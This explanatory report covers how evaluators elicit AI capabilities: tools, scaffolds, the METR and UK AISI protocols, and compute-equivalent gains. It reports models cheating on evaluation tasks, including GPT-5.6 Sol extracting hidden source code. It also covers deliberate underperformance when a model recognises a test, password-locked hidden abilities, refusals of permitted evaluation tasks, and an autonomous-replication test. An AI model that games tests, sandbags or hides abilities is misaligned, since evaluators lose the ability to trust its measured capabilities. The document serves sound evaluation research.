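# Estimating what AI models could do with tools and access they have not yet been given

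## What does it mean for a model to lack an ability only because it lacks tools?

An AI system's abilities depend on both the trained model and the equipment around it. A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. The same model connected to a web browser, a program that runs code or a robot arm may do things that nobody saw in tests of the model alone. Developers and government institutes test new models for dangerous abilities with the tools they have at the time, and users add others later. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, larger budgets or fine-tuning (a short round of extra training). The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a test measured and what the same model can do when better equipped or prompted.

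Part of that gap comes from missing tools. Sometimes the model has the ability and lacks only a tool it needs to do the task. In other cases the tool does a good share of the work itself, and then it is hard to say whether the missing ability was the model's or the tool's.

### Models, scaffolds and agents

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output. Running the model produces only that output, so an output that reads "delete the file" does not itself delete the file.

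To let a model act, somebody writes a program around it. *You don't need long context* (2026) describes about the simplest possible version. The program puts the task into a first message, and the model answers with one command in Bash, a language for controlling a computer by typing. Suppose the task is to count the error messages in a server's log. The model writes a command to search the log for the word "error" and count the matches. The command is only text until the program passes it to the computer, which runs it and returns the number 412, or an error message if the model got the file's name wrong. The program adds the command and its result to the conversation and calls the model again. The model can then write another command or submit its answer with an agreed command. When it submits, the program records the answer and stops.

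The surrounding program is the *scaffold*; many papers from 2026 call it a harness. A model running in a scaffold that lets it act in a loop and see the results is an *agent*. *When Agents Fail* (2026) writes this as Agent = H[M], a harness H applied to a model M. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) breaks the harness into three procedures, C, U and T. The state s at step t holds the history, the files, any plan and the remaining budget. C builds a context c from the state. The model's only part is to draw an action a from its distribution π(a|c). U then carries out the action and returns an observation and a new state, and T decides whether to stop.

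A test score measures a model and its harness together. Wang and colleagues ran five models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, changing only the harness within a comparison. The harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variance in outcomes, and no harness was best everywhere.

### What the tests are for

An evaluation gives an AI system an input and applies a grading rule to the output. For agents, the grader should check the actual result rather than the agent's own report. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, when success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

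A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a weapon or attacking networks. It is meant to be run in a controlled setting before the system is released. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) describes the purpose as lowering the risk that somebody gives a dangerous system the access it would need to do damage. On that view, a test can be worth running even if it misses some dangerous systems.

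Whether a system *would* do something harmful (its propensity) is separate from whether it could. GPT-3.5 usually refused to write harmful content, but users who got around the refusals showed that it was able to.

Evaluators also limit tests with a *token budget*, the amount of text a model may read and write on a task before they stop it (a token is a word or a piece of one). A common measure of how far an agent gets is its *time horizon*. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the independent AI evaluator METR, defines this by the time a human expert needs, so an agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert an hour. METR calculates the horizon from over a hundred software tasks, and it does not carry over to other work. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that horizons for operating a computer by sight were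 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly.

### Three kinds of capability

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, provides the most useful vocabulary for discussing missing tools. Apollo Research, a London organisation that evaluates AI systems, published it in November 2023. The paper analyses AI systems, each consisting of a model, its standing prompts and any database from which it retrieves text. An *affordance* is a resource or opportunity to act that is available to the system, such as a tool, network access, money or a human helper. The paper distinguishes three sets of behaviours.

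*Absolute capability* is what a system could do given any possible set of affordances. A trained model that is stored but not running on any computer has the absolute capability to act as a chatbot, even though it can't currently do anything.

*Contextual capability* is what a system can do with the affordances it has now. A system may have the absolute capability to browse the web, but it lacks the contextual capability if it has no internet connection.

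*Reachable capability* adds everything the system could do with affordances it can obtain from where it stands. The paper's example is GPT-4, which may fail to add two six-digit numbers. If it can browse the web, it can find an online calculator and get the sum that way, so six-digit addition is reachable. (How far a system can go in equipping itself is a large subject of its own.)

Four things determine which affordances a system has:

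- How widely people distribute it. Public release and open-sourcing count here, and so does theft of the model's weights.
- Its actuators, interfaces and scaffolding, such as robot arms, code interpreters, plugins, or other copies of a model that read its output.
- Whether it trains online or offline. Training on a fixed body of text gives a system almost nothing to act on. A system that learns from live conversations can affect people while it is still in training.
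- Guardrails, which take affordances away. A filter may block certain outputs, or the system may need a human's permission before it spends money or runs code.

Sharkey and colleagues hold that a new tool increases a system's contextual and reachable capability but leaves its absolute capability unchanged. Contextual capability covers the behaviours a system could exhibit with the affordances it has today, while absolute capability covers those it could exhibit with any affordances anyone could imagine. Absolute capability therefore already includes whatever the system could do with the new tool, and it changes only when the system itself changes. During offline training, for example, absolute capability may grow enormously while the system can still do nothing except predict the next batch of text.

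So the constancy is true by definition, and no experiment could refute it. It lets evaluators explain why a model that can do nothing today may still be worth worrying about, and why Apollo wants audits of new affordances as well as new models.

### Where the framework strains

The first difficulty is that tools come with instructions. Sharkey and colleagues count prompts as part of the system, and they accept that a system may gain hacking skills from hacking software documentation in its prompt. Changing the prompt therefore creates a different system with different absolute capabilities. But a browsing tool normally comes with a prompt that explains how to browse. Connecting the tool does not change absolute capabilities, but adding the instructions may, and in practice an evaluator gets both at once.

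The line between contextual and reachable abilities is also blurry. If GPT-4 already has a browser, using it to find a calculator presumably counts as reachable rather than contextual because it takes a few steps. But everything an agent does takes a few steps, so this doesn't clearly separate the two categories.

The phrase "any possible affordance" is a bigger problem, because human helpers are affordances. Under a literal reading, a program that only forwards emails has the absolute capability to design an aircraft, since it could forward them to an engineer who does the design. Sharkey and colleagues evidently do not mean this, because elsewhere in the paper they say that if inspection showed a system had no knowledge of dangerous pathogens, one could predict that it couldn't give instructions for a bioweapon. Under the literal definition, that prediction would fail once the system was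 given a search engine, which could supply the missing knowledge.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) describe what they take to be practitioners' working definition, on which a model can do something if there are *some* background conditions in which it reliably does it. Background conditions include the prompt and the scaffold, so this definition is similar to absolute capability. Their counterexample to it is a prompt that tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model did no addition. If the prompt supplied the right answer each time, any model that can copy text would count as able to add perfectly.

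They fix this by counting only the outputs best explained as directed at the task, and they offer a behavioural check. The model's answer should change if 23 is changed to 24, but not if "23 + 34" is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". The copying model fails because it still outputs 57 when 23 becomes 24.

This helps only partly with tools. A model with a calculator passes the check easily, because its total changes when the numbers change but not when the wording does. The repair rules out cheating prompts, but it doesn't settle how much of the credit belongs to the calculator. Harding and Sharadin also suggest treating whatever stays fixed across all evaluations as part of the model, and they think that very complex scaffolding amounts to a new model. On that view, the new model has the ability, which the old one never had. That seems sensible, though "very complex" is a vague boundary,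 and they regard the choice as largely conventional.

They call the opposite situation *masking*. If a model can produce hate speech but a perfect content filter blocks it, the model keeps its general ability and the filter masks it. Guardrails in Apollo's sense also mask abilities, as does the missing internet connection. The calculator case is different because the model had no underlying ability to mask.

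*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) proves that tools strictly expand what a language model can produce. A model with a tool can ignore it, so it loses nothing. To show that the model can also gain something, the proof uses a problem whose solution requires the output of a random oracle, an idealised black box that returns a random m-bit string for each new input and the same string when an input is repeated. A model with access can query the oracle, while a model without access has to guess and is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ, which is less than one in 10³⁰ for m = 100. The gain can be made arbitrarily large by increasing m, and it comes entirely from the oracle, which shows how little a model may need to contribute to an ability it gains from a tool.

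### Does the scaffold reveal an ability or create one?

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises the same difficulty about prompts and scaffolds. For example, a model that can add but not multiply might succeed at multiplication when a prompt explains exhaustively, with demonstrations, how to multiply by repeated addition. It is then unclear whether the prompt revealed an ability or induced one. The paper leaves this as an open problem and warns that evaluators may credit a model with an ability it learned from the test itself, even when the test is well designed. For a safety evaluator, this mistake is less worrying than missing an ability the model has, but it produces false alarms.

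A scaffold can supply much of the skill a task requires. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. Over 72 runs, its score rose by 0.275 on average, and every run beat the unassisted baseline. The best scaffold raised the score by 0.423, to 0.912. The paper attributes these gains to the strong model working out the task's structure in advance and writing it into the scaffold, so that the weak model only has to follow it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) lists tasks that a language model cannot do at all without a scaffold, such as synthesising chemicals or playing Minecraft.

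Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, try to make the distinction between eliciting and creating a capability testable. They write about post-training, the training a model gets after its initial large-scale training, but the idea carries over to tools. They define a model's *accessible support* as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within finite budgets. A method counts as elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more frequent, and as creation if it enlarges the set.

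The mathematics behind this is short. Let p₀(y|x) be the probability that the original model gives response y to prompt x. Reward it for good responses, with a penalty of strength β for drifting away from the original, and the best attainable distribution is

q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β),

where R is the reward. Training of this kind multiplies old probabilities. A rare response overtakes a common one once its advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of the ratio between their original probabilities. For a response a million times rarer that means about 13.8, which strong training can supply, and the result may look like a sudden new skill. But where p₀ is zero, no reward helps, because zero times anything is zero.

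Li and Liu sort behaviours into four groups by how hard they are to get from a model. The model produces the first group routinely. The second group is rare but appears with enough sampling. The third lies behind a barrier, a long series of unlikely intermediate steps that ordinary sampling never gets through. The fourth has no support in the model's output distribution. Tools matter mainly for the last two groups, because a tool can store intermediate results and supply information that the model does not contain.

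Before calling an ability new, an evaluator can therefore sample the bare model many more times and see whether it ever succeeds. The weak point is the word "practically", because what is practically within reach depends on the number of attempts. An evaluator who makes 100 attempts will probably miss a behaviour that appears once in 10,000, but an attacker who makes a million will almost certainly find it. Li and Liu acknowledge that accessible support depends on the budget and has no unique estimator. The line between revealing an ability and creating one therefore moves with the money available, which is awkward if a safety decision depends on it.

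### One sum, three missing pieces

In Apollo's addition example, a file contains two six-digit numbers, and the task is to report their sum.

Suppose the model adds six-digit numbers correctly whenever someone types them into the prompt, but cannot open files. With a file reader, it can also add numbers stored in a file. An evaluator could have found this out beforehand by pasting the numbers into the prompt. The tool only removed an obstacle, so it is fair to say that the model lacked the ability only because it lacked a tool. The same is true of cold storage and the missing internet connection.

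A model without tools can also fail at a task because the method it knows takes too many steps to write out. Lin and Xu compare a short Python loop that checks ten million numbers with the same checks written out in prose. The loop takes a few dozen tokens, while the prose runs to millions of steps. They call a strategy *feasible* under a token budget B if the model can produce at least one version of it that uses at most B tokens in total, counting the prompt, the model's own text and everything that passes to and from the tool. For any B, there is a problem large enough that the loop fits within the budget and the prose does not.

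Now suppose the numbers are in the prompt and the model still gets the total wrong. A calculator fixes the error, this time by supplying a skill the model lacks. An evaluator can confirm this by swapping in a faulty calculator that adds one to every total. If the system's answers are all one too high, the calculator is doing the adding. The model still has to recognize that the task calls for a sum, copy twelve digits correctly and report the result. Those steps are trivial here but might be most of the work in a harder task. Testing the model's arithmetic without tools would not have helped predict this success. An evaluator would have needed to find out what calculators can do and whether the model could operate one.

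*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* suggests looking at concepts from game theory, such as the Shapley value, to divide the credit between a model and its tools. The Shapley value gives each member of a team its average contribution over all the orders in which the team could assemble. With the calculator, the model alone scores 0, the calculator alone scores 0 and the two together score 1, so each gets half the credit. The file reader produces the same scores and the same split, so the Shapley value doesn't distinguish a tool that removes an obstacle from one that supplies a skill the model lacks.

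In the remaining case, the model has a calculator but doesn't call it, or writes its requests in a format the calculator rejects. The calculator doesn't help until the model learns to use it, either from a page of instructions or from training. An evaluator who tests the model as soon as it gets the calculator will therefore record a failure that may be temporary.

Lin and Xu observed something close to this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, after training it to solve competition mathematics with a Python interpreter. On one hard problem, four of its sixteen attempts ran no code. After they changed the training to favour early use of the interpreter, all sixteen attempts ran code, and the median number of calls rose from 2 to 13. But accuracy on the contest as a whole did not measurably change, so a model can learn to use a tool far more often without benefiting more from it.

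The paper's main result is much larger. On 512 difficult problems, with 256 attempts at each, the model with the interpreter solved 15.4% that the text-only model never solved, and failed to solve only 1.8% that the text-only model could. Even on the most abstract problems, where there is little to compute, it kept a lead of about 9%, partly because it used code to test guesses before attempting a proof. But the model with the interpreter had also been trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward) to use it, while the text-only model in that comparison appears to be Qwen3-8B without such training. The 15.4% therefore combines the effect of the tool with the effect of that training, so it doesn't show how much an evaluator would have seen by simply switching the interpreter on.

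## How do evaluators bring out the most a model can do?

In early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, tested whether the model could survive and spread on its own. OpenAI described the test in GPT-4's system card. The team put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. They gave this program a cloud server, a little money and an account with a language-model service, and found that it could not earn more money and set up further copies. But the team had only early versions of GPT-4, which could process less text at once than the released version, and could not fine-tune them. OpenAI acknowledged that fine-tuning for the task might change the result.

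So the test showed that GPT-4 failed in one particular set-up. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues more generally that a claim about a model's capabilities is really about a testing configuration if it leaves out how the testers elicited them.

Evaluators have since made elicitation more procedural. METR (2024), which began as ARC's evaluation team, published an example protocol. Evaluators first improve the agent on development tasks, then run it on separate test tasks with a set token budget for each, then score the runs and combine the scores.

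### From a bare model to a tested agent

In its guidelines on elicitation, METR aims for a score that covers the abilities "likely to be accessible with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". It gives three reasons for not just testing the model as is. Somebody may steal or download the model and fine-tune it. Even if that doesn't happen, many users will try prompts and tools that the evaluators never thought of. And a developer could alter a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping most of the underlying ability. This is harder to get away with when evaluators are working to improve the model's performance.

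Evaluators start with a baseline, because otherwise they can't tell whether the later steps helped. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tells researchers to establish a baseline, choose a specific type of analysis and run a small pilot study. METR adds a comparison with older models. If a new model is noticeably worse than its predecessors at following instructions or using its tools in the right format, the set-up is probably at fault.

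When a model refuses a hacking task, evaluators learn nothing about whether it can hack. Developers can give them a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to decline harmful requests. METR also asks for at least basic fine-tuning in following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent.

Then the evaluators supply tools and build the scaffold. METR's minimum is room to reason in writing, a command line whose output the model can see, and a way to handle tasks too long for the model's context (the text it can take in at once). UK AISI lists other techniques, such as generating several answers and keeping the best, or having several copies of the model criticise each other's work.

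A new scaffold usually needs debugging, and evaluators should do that on tasks they will not use for the final score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), calls neglecting this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation". As a starting point, it suggests exploring two to five tasks by hand, using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and keeping the remaining 20–30% for one final run.

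Suppose an evaluator tries 50 prompts on the same 25 tasks, and every prompt has a true success rate of 50%. By chance alone, the scores will spread around 50% with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25), or 10 percentage points, and the best prompt will typically score about 72%. On fresh tasks, that prompt will average 50%. Fitting an agent too closely to the development tasks can also make it worse at the test tasks, which matters more to an evaluator trying not to miss a dangerous ability.

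METR's evaluators repeatedly find the most important causes of failure on the development tasks and address them. Under METR's rule, they stop when they have dealt with every easily fixable fault and have either addressed all the major types of failure, or addressed the top five and found that new ones keep appearing.

### Which failures count against the model

Nobody can try everything a determined outsider might, so METR does a moderate amount of elicitation, looks at why the remaining attempts failed, and judges which of those failures more work would remove.

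*Spurious* failures have little to do with ability, and a fix that works for one set of tasks works for nearly all others. For example, a bug may cut off the end of the instructions. The model may refuse, claim it can't use the internet when it has a browser, or do half the job and suggest that someone else finish it. Evaluators should correct all of these failures, even in the final test. They can repair the fault and rerun the task, patch it and let the agent continue, or count the attempt as a success.

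METR calls failures "real" if they have no obvious fix, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept or struggles to use information from earlier in its context. Evaluators should make an honest attempt to reduce these failures on the development tasks, but any that occur in the final test still count as failures.

METR calls a failure a *tradeoff* if fixing it on one task may cause problems on others. An agent that checks every step carefully may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could make it careless on other tasks. Evaluators may either correct tradeoffs during the final test, as they would a bug, or work on them beforehand and accept any that remain.

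METR suggests recognising a spurious failure by asking whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it, and whether it keeps recurring in the same direction. If a model always assumes that tasks are easier than they are, adding a line to the prompt may fix the problem. If its estimates of how many tokens an approach will use are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, it probably has a real weakness.

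These judgements can matter more than anything else in the evaluation. Suppose an agent succeeds at 14 of 40 test tasks, and 10 of its 26 failures are refusals or crashes. Its score is 35% if those 10 count as failures and 60% if they count as successes. The second figure may be too high, since the agent might have failed some of those tasks anyway, but in a safety test it is better to overestimate an agent than to underestimate it. METR also wants to stop evaluators from using their discretion to make a model look weaker. If the score falls significantly after evaluators exclude or repeat runs, METR regards that as evidence of gaming.

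The scheme is least convincing where tools are missing. METR counts poor tooling as a spurious cause of failure, but it counts the failure as "real" if the ideal tool would take a lot of labour to identify or build. That rule is reasonable for estimating what a casual user could do next month, but much less useful for estimating what a well-funded group could do in a year. METR described the guidelines as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or checked that the categories work as expected.

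### What turns up in the transcripts

Evaluators can only classify failures if they read what the agent did. In a study of its own tests, UK AISI ran nine models from two developers ten times each on 71 hacking exercises, producing 6,390 transcripts. In each exercise, the agent had up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt to find a hidden string called a flag. It worked in a simple loop of acting and seeing the result (known as ReAct), with Bash, Python, two reverse-engineering tools and a tool for submitting the flag.

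The headline results looked good, with the newest model from each developer solving 55% of the tasks at least once. But one older model, B4, often refused to do the tasks. About 30% of its transcripts ran to around 800 messages, and in those, 95% of its messages were variations of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually sent these refusals through the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

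How much refusals lower a score depends on how they are spread across tasks. Since UK AISI counted a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded, evenly spread refusals would have a limited effect. A model with a 20% chance of success on each genuine attempt solves a task 89% of the time if it makes all ten attempts, and 79% of the time if it refuses three of them. But if the model refuses the same tasks every time, it scores zero on them regardless of its ability.

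Other models wrote polite messages giving up on the task. Model A1's farewell began "My dearest friend" and explained at length why the task was impossible. As such messages grew longer, the agents tended to stop calling their tools. UK AISI also found that two models from one developer hardly used their reasoning mode, although the researchers had set it to "high". Usage-policy warnings appeared in 31% of the transcripts from B5, one of the two top scorers. UK AISI did not fix these faults and rerun the tests, so it could not tell how many more tasks the models would have solved without them.

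Searching for suspicious words doesn't find everything. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from UK AISI, its American counterpart, METR and others, uses a search for refusals as its worked example. The search terms were "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and they missed clear refusals because different models phrase them differently. Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to read some transcripts by hand before automating anything. Good candidates are attempts that ran into a limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

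Transcripts also reveal faults in the tests. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected examples from many evaluators. A scoring bug in one set of software tasks led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In their own case study, agents acted as customer-service staff for an airline and were scored on whether they succeeded in all five attempts. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had hidden nearly half of the agents' performance on this measure. Kirgis and colleagues also list cases in which scores were too high, such as when agents found the answers to hacking exercises in online blogs.

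### METR's practice in 2026

By January 2026, METR (2026) was measuring time horizons on 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. It had moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, an open-source framework from UK AISI. To check whether the move affected results, METR ran five models under both systems. Most scored about the same, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under the old system, apparently because they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts.

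In February, METR (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 to compare its simple default scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Neither product did better. This suggests that METR's scaffolds don't hold those two models back on software tasks relative to these products, though a scaffold built for one kind of task could still improve performance a good deal.

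Successes were harder to interpret than failures when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which put the model's 50% time horizon at about 11 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400.

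METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based that judgement on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, rather than on the elicitation results. METR also thinks that the wording of a scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. This complicates elicitation, which consists largely of adjusting prompts to raise the score.

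### Whom does the evaluator stand in for?

Evaluators may do all this carefully and find that the model still cannot do the dangerous task. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes two conclusions they might want to draw.

Evaluators might want to know how far *people* could push the model. They then play the part of misusers, and what the test shows depends on how their labour and skill compare with those of real misusers. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors trying to get dangerous help from a model. The contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might try the same, and each is probably more skilled, so if they fail, the lone terrorists will probably fail too. But the contractors can't represent the entire machine-learning community, which may publish better methods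 next year. A developer can repeat the test as methods improve and respond if the result changes, but only if it keeps the model on its own servers instead of letting anyone download it.

UK AISI uses elicitation in a similar way. Malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing, so fewer of them can use an ability that appears only with an elaborate multi-agent set-up.

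The evaluators might instead want to know whether the *model* will do something in deployment that it did not do in the test. Being cleverer than the misusers doesn't help them here, because something in the deployed setting may bring out behaviour that the test did not. A model may still be averse to harmful tasks after helpful-only training, or it may imitate what a person would do even where it has a better method of its own. It may also underperform deliberately when it recognises a test.

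Redwood Research argues that ordinary helpful-only training should remove habits that appear in many tasks. An aversion to harm, for instance, will probably appear in training if developers include some dangerous tasks. Habits confined to a few tasks may survive, and then the developer can fine-tune the model on the dangerous ability itself. For this to work, whatever holds the model back on the test tasks must also hold it back on the training tasks, the training must penalise it, and the penalty must remove it.

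Each of these conditions can fail. If only ten tasks are suitable, and five are used for training and five for testing, the problem may affect just one of the test tasks. Human graders can't reward a better performance if they don't recognise it as better. Human demonstrations may teach the wrong method. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so a model that learned to copy the experts might do worse than one left to its own approach. Redwood Research regards how well elicitation works as ultimately a messy empirical question, which seems right.

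### Testing the methods on abilities known to be there

Researchers can measure how well elicitation works by deliberately hiding an ability in a model and then trying to recover it. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) did this with models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. The researchers knew what each model could do with the password, so they could see how much of that ability each method recovered without it. They also made models whose hidden abilities were harder to recover, using *circuit-breaking*, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal workings on chosen inputs.

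The study compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which means altering the numbers inside the model while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, but steering failed. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from the circuit-broken models. Combining methods seemed to help, but the study recommends fine-tuning whenever evaluators can do it.

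Redwood Research's argument suggests that this happens because the model already has the skill and a fairly simple rule suppresses it. Fine-tuning can remove such a rule with few examples, much as it removes refusals. A prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it has to work around the rule. That may be easier when the answer is a single letter than when it is a long program, which one bad line can ruin.

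Success with password-locked models is weaker evidence about abilities that nobody hid. A password-locked model has the complete skill because researchers added the lock afterwards. An ordinary model may have only parts of a skill, or may never have combined them, so fine-tuning might be teaching it something new. Redwood Research also notes that models that underperform naturally may do so by a different mechanism. Its own argument implies that the mechanism should not matter much, and tests on several kinds of hidden ability would help to check this. The second problem it raises is harder to get around. Experimenters can only check whether a method recovers performance that somebody has already seen, so these experiments cannot cover an ability that nobody has yet managed to elicit.

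Companies have been slow to use the method these experiments support. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, found that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions of its models trained for specific dangerous tasks, and found limited evidence that it had done this testing.

### Is the result only a lower bound?

If evaluators fail to get a model to do a task, that proves very little about whether it can. Others may succeed later with different methods or more time.

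METR accepts this, writing that if another team tried 100 strategies, one might well produce large gains within a week. It therefore asks evaluators to declare only that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Others can check this later by having a second team try to beat the result, or by comparing the forecast with what agents go on to achieve. Redwood Research answers that a safety decision needs only a bound on what particular people could do in particular conditions. A team clearly stronger than those people can provide that bound, at least until the conditions change.

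Both replies are sound, but they depend on the elicitation having gone well. When METR tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, it could not confidently set an upper bound on the model's abilities, because ten days had not been enough to eliminate the spurious failures and small changes to the scaffold were still producing substantial gains. An evaluator in that position has only a lower bound. Even that bound may be too high, because a score can credit a model with tasks it never really solved, as the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

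### What outside evaluators need

Outside evaluators can carry out only the parts of the procedure for which the developer gives them enough access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three depths of access to the model in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

| Access | What evaluators can do | What it adds to elicitation |
|---|---|---|
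| Black-box | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the raw reasoning or a helpful-only version | Prompts, tools and scaffolds; telling refusal from inability |
| Grey-box | Also fine-tune on their own data and see the probabilities of output tokens | Finding abilities that prompts miss; more precise estimates from fewer samples |
| White-box | Also inspect and change the model's internal states and design their own training objective | Looking for hidden abilities inside the model |

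Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, which rules out fine-tuning, the method that did best in *The Elicitation Game*. Access to token probabilities would also help, because they could reveal a short dangerous answer that is too rare to appear in ordinary sampling.

Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access to their models. Evaluators who can fine-tune a model can make a dangerous version of it, and token probabilities can reveal details of its design. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and controlling access through an interface.

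Evaluators also need time and information, especially the system prompt and tools that the deployed model will have. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't build their own scaffolds or repeat failed tests, the two tasks that make up most of elicitation.

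Access also comes with conditions on what evaluators may publish. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. METR had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, and had no right to approve the final report. They could still keep their non-public information out of it. Any company could also leave without METR saying so, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out.

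## How much do tools and scaffolding add, and how is the gain measured?

Suppose an evaluator gives a model a web browser and its score on a test rises from 40% to 52%. Whether that is a large gain depends on the test, since 12 points on one may be harder to get than 30 on another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, the 2023 review by Tom Davidson and three co-authors, converts such gains to a common measure, the *compute-equivalent gain* (CEG). The CEG is how much more *training compute* (the computation used to train a model) would have raised the score by the same amount.

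### From points to training compute

The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its score p without the enhancement. The training should be efficient, so that no smaller amount of compute would have reached p.
2. Add the enhancement to a model trained with the same C and measure the new score, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that would reach p* without the enhancement.
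4. Divide: CEG = C′/C.

Step 3 needs a curve that relates compute to scores. The simplest assumption is that the score rises by b points each time training compute grows tenfold. An enhancement worth g points then has

CEG = 10^(g/b).

In the browser example, let C be 10²⁴ operations and b be 15. The 12-point gain equals 12/15, or 0.8, of a tenfold increase in compute, so the CEG is 10^0.8, or about 6.3. Without the browser, the developer would have needed about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to reach 52%.

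If b is only 3, the same 12 points give a CEG of 10⁴, or 10,000. So a large CEG may mean that the tool is very good, or just that extra training hardly helps on that test.

Often the only comparison available is with a second model rather than a curve. If a model trained with five times the compute scores 50% without a browser, and the small model scores higher with one, the CEG is above 5. Most of the review's figures are lower bounds of this kind.

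### What tools were worth in 2023

Davidson and colleagues looked at over a dozen enhancements. Most had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 5 on at least one test, and many had a CEG above 20.

Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train and Toolformer 1.5 × 10²², so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) was above 20. On another set of questions, the CEG was above 7. The translator did not significantly improve translation.

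For WebGPT, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,200 demonstrations of people answering questions with a web browser. The review puts its CEG at about 13, because training on eight times as many demonstrations helped more than moving from a 13-billion-parameter model to the 175-billion one. Both sides of that comparison had a browser, so it measures the gain from additional demonstrations of browser use. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, provides a cleaner comparison. On that test, the smallest model gained more from WebGPT than from being scaled up to full size, which implies a CEG above 220. But the WebGPT model also generated several answers and submitted the best, so the gain can't all be attributed to the browser.

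The main figure for agents comes from LATS, a scaffold that explores several courses of action and keeps track of which look promising. GPT-3.5 running in LATS outscored GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on HumanEval, a programming test. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times GPT-3.5's, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) was above 10. LATS tried five options at each of up to eight stages and called the model twice for each option, for a total of up to 80 calls per problem. On a question-answering test, the formula gives a CEG of 10^(39/15), or about 400, based on a line drawn through just two models. That estimate is very uncertain, according to the review.

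The fine-tuning needed to add the enhancements typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, with about 0.1% for Toolformer and 0.01% for WebGPT. GPT-4's training compute is estimated to have cost around $50 million, so 0.01% of that would be $5,000, excluding labour. A great many organisations can therefore afford to improve a frontier model that very few could train. That is partly why Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, a margin below the level of ability thought dangerous.

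### Why the figures are rough

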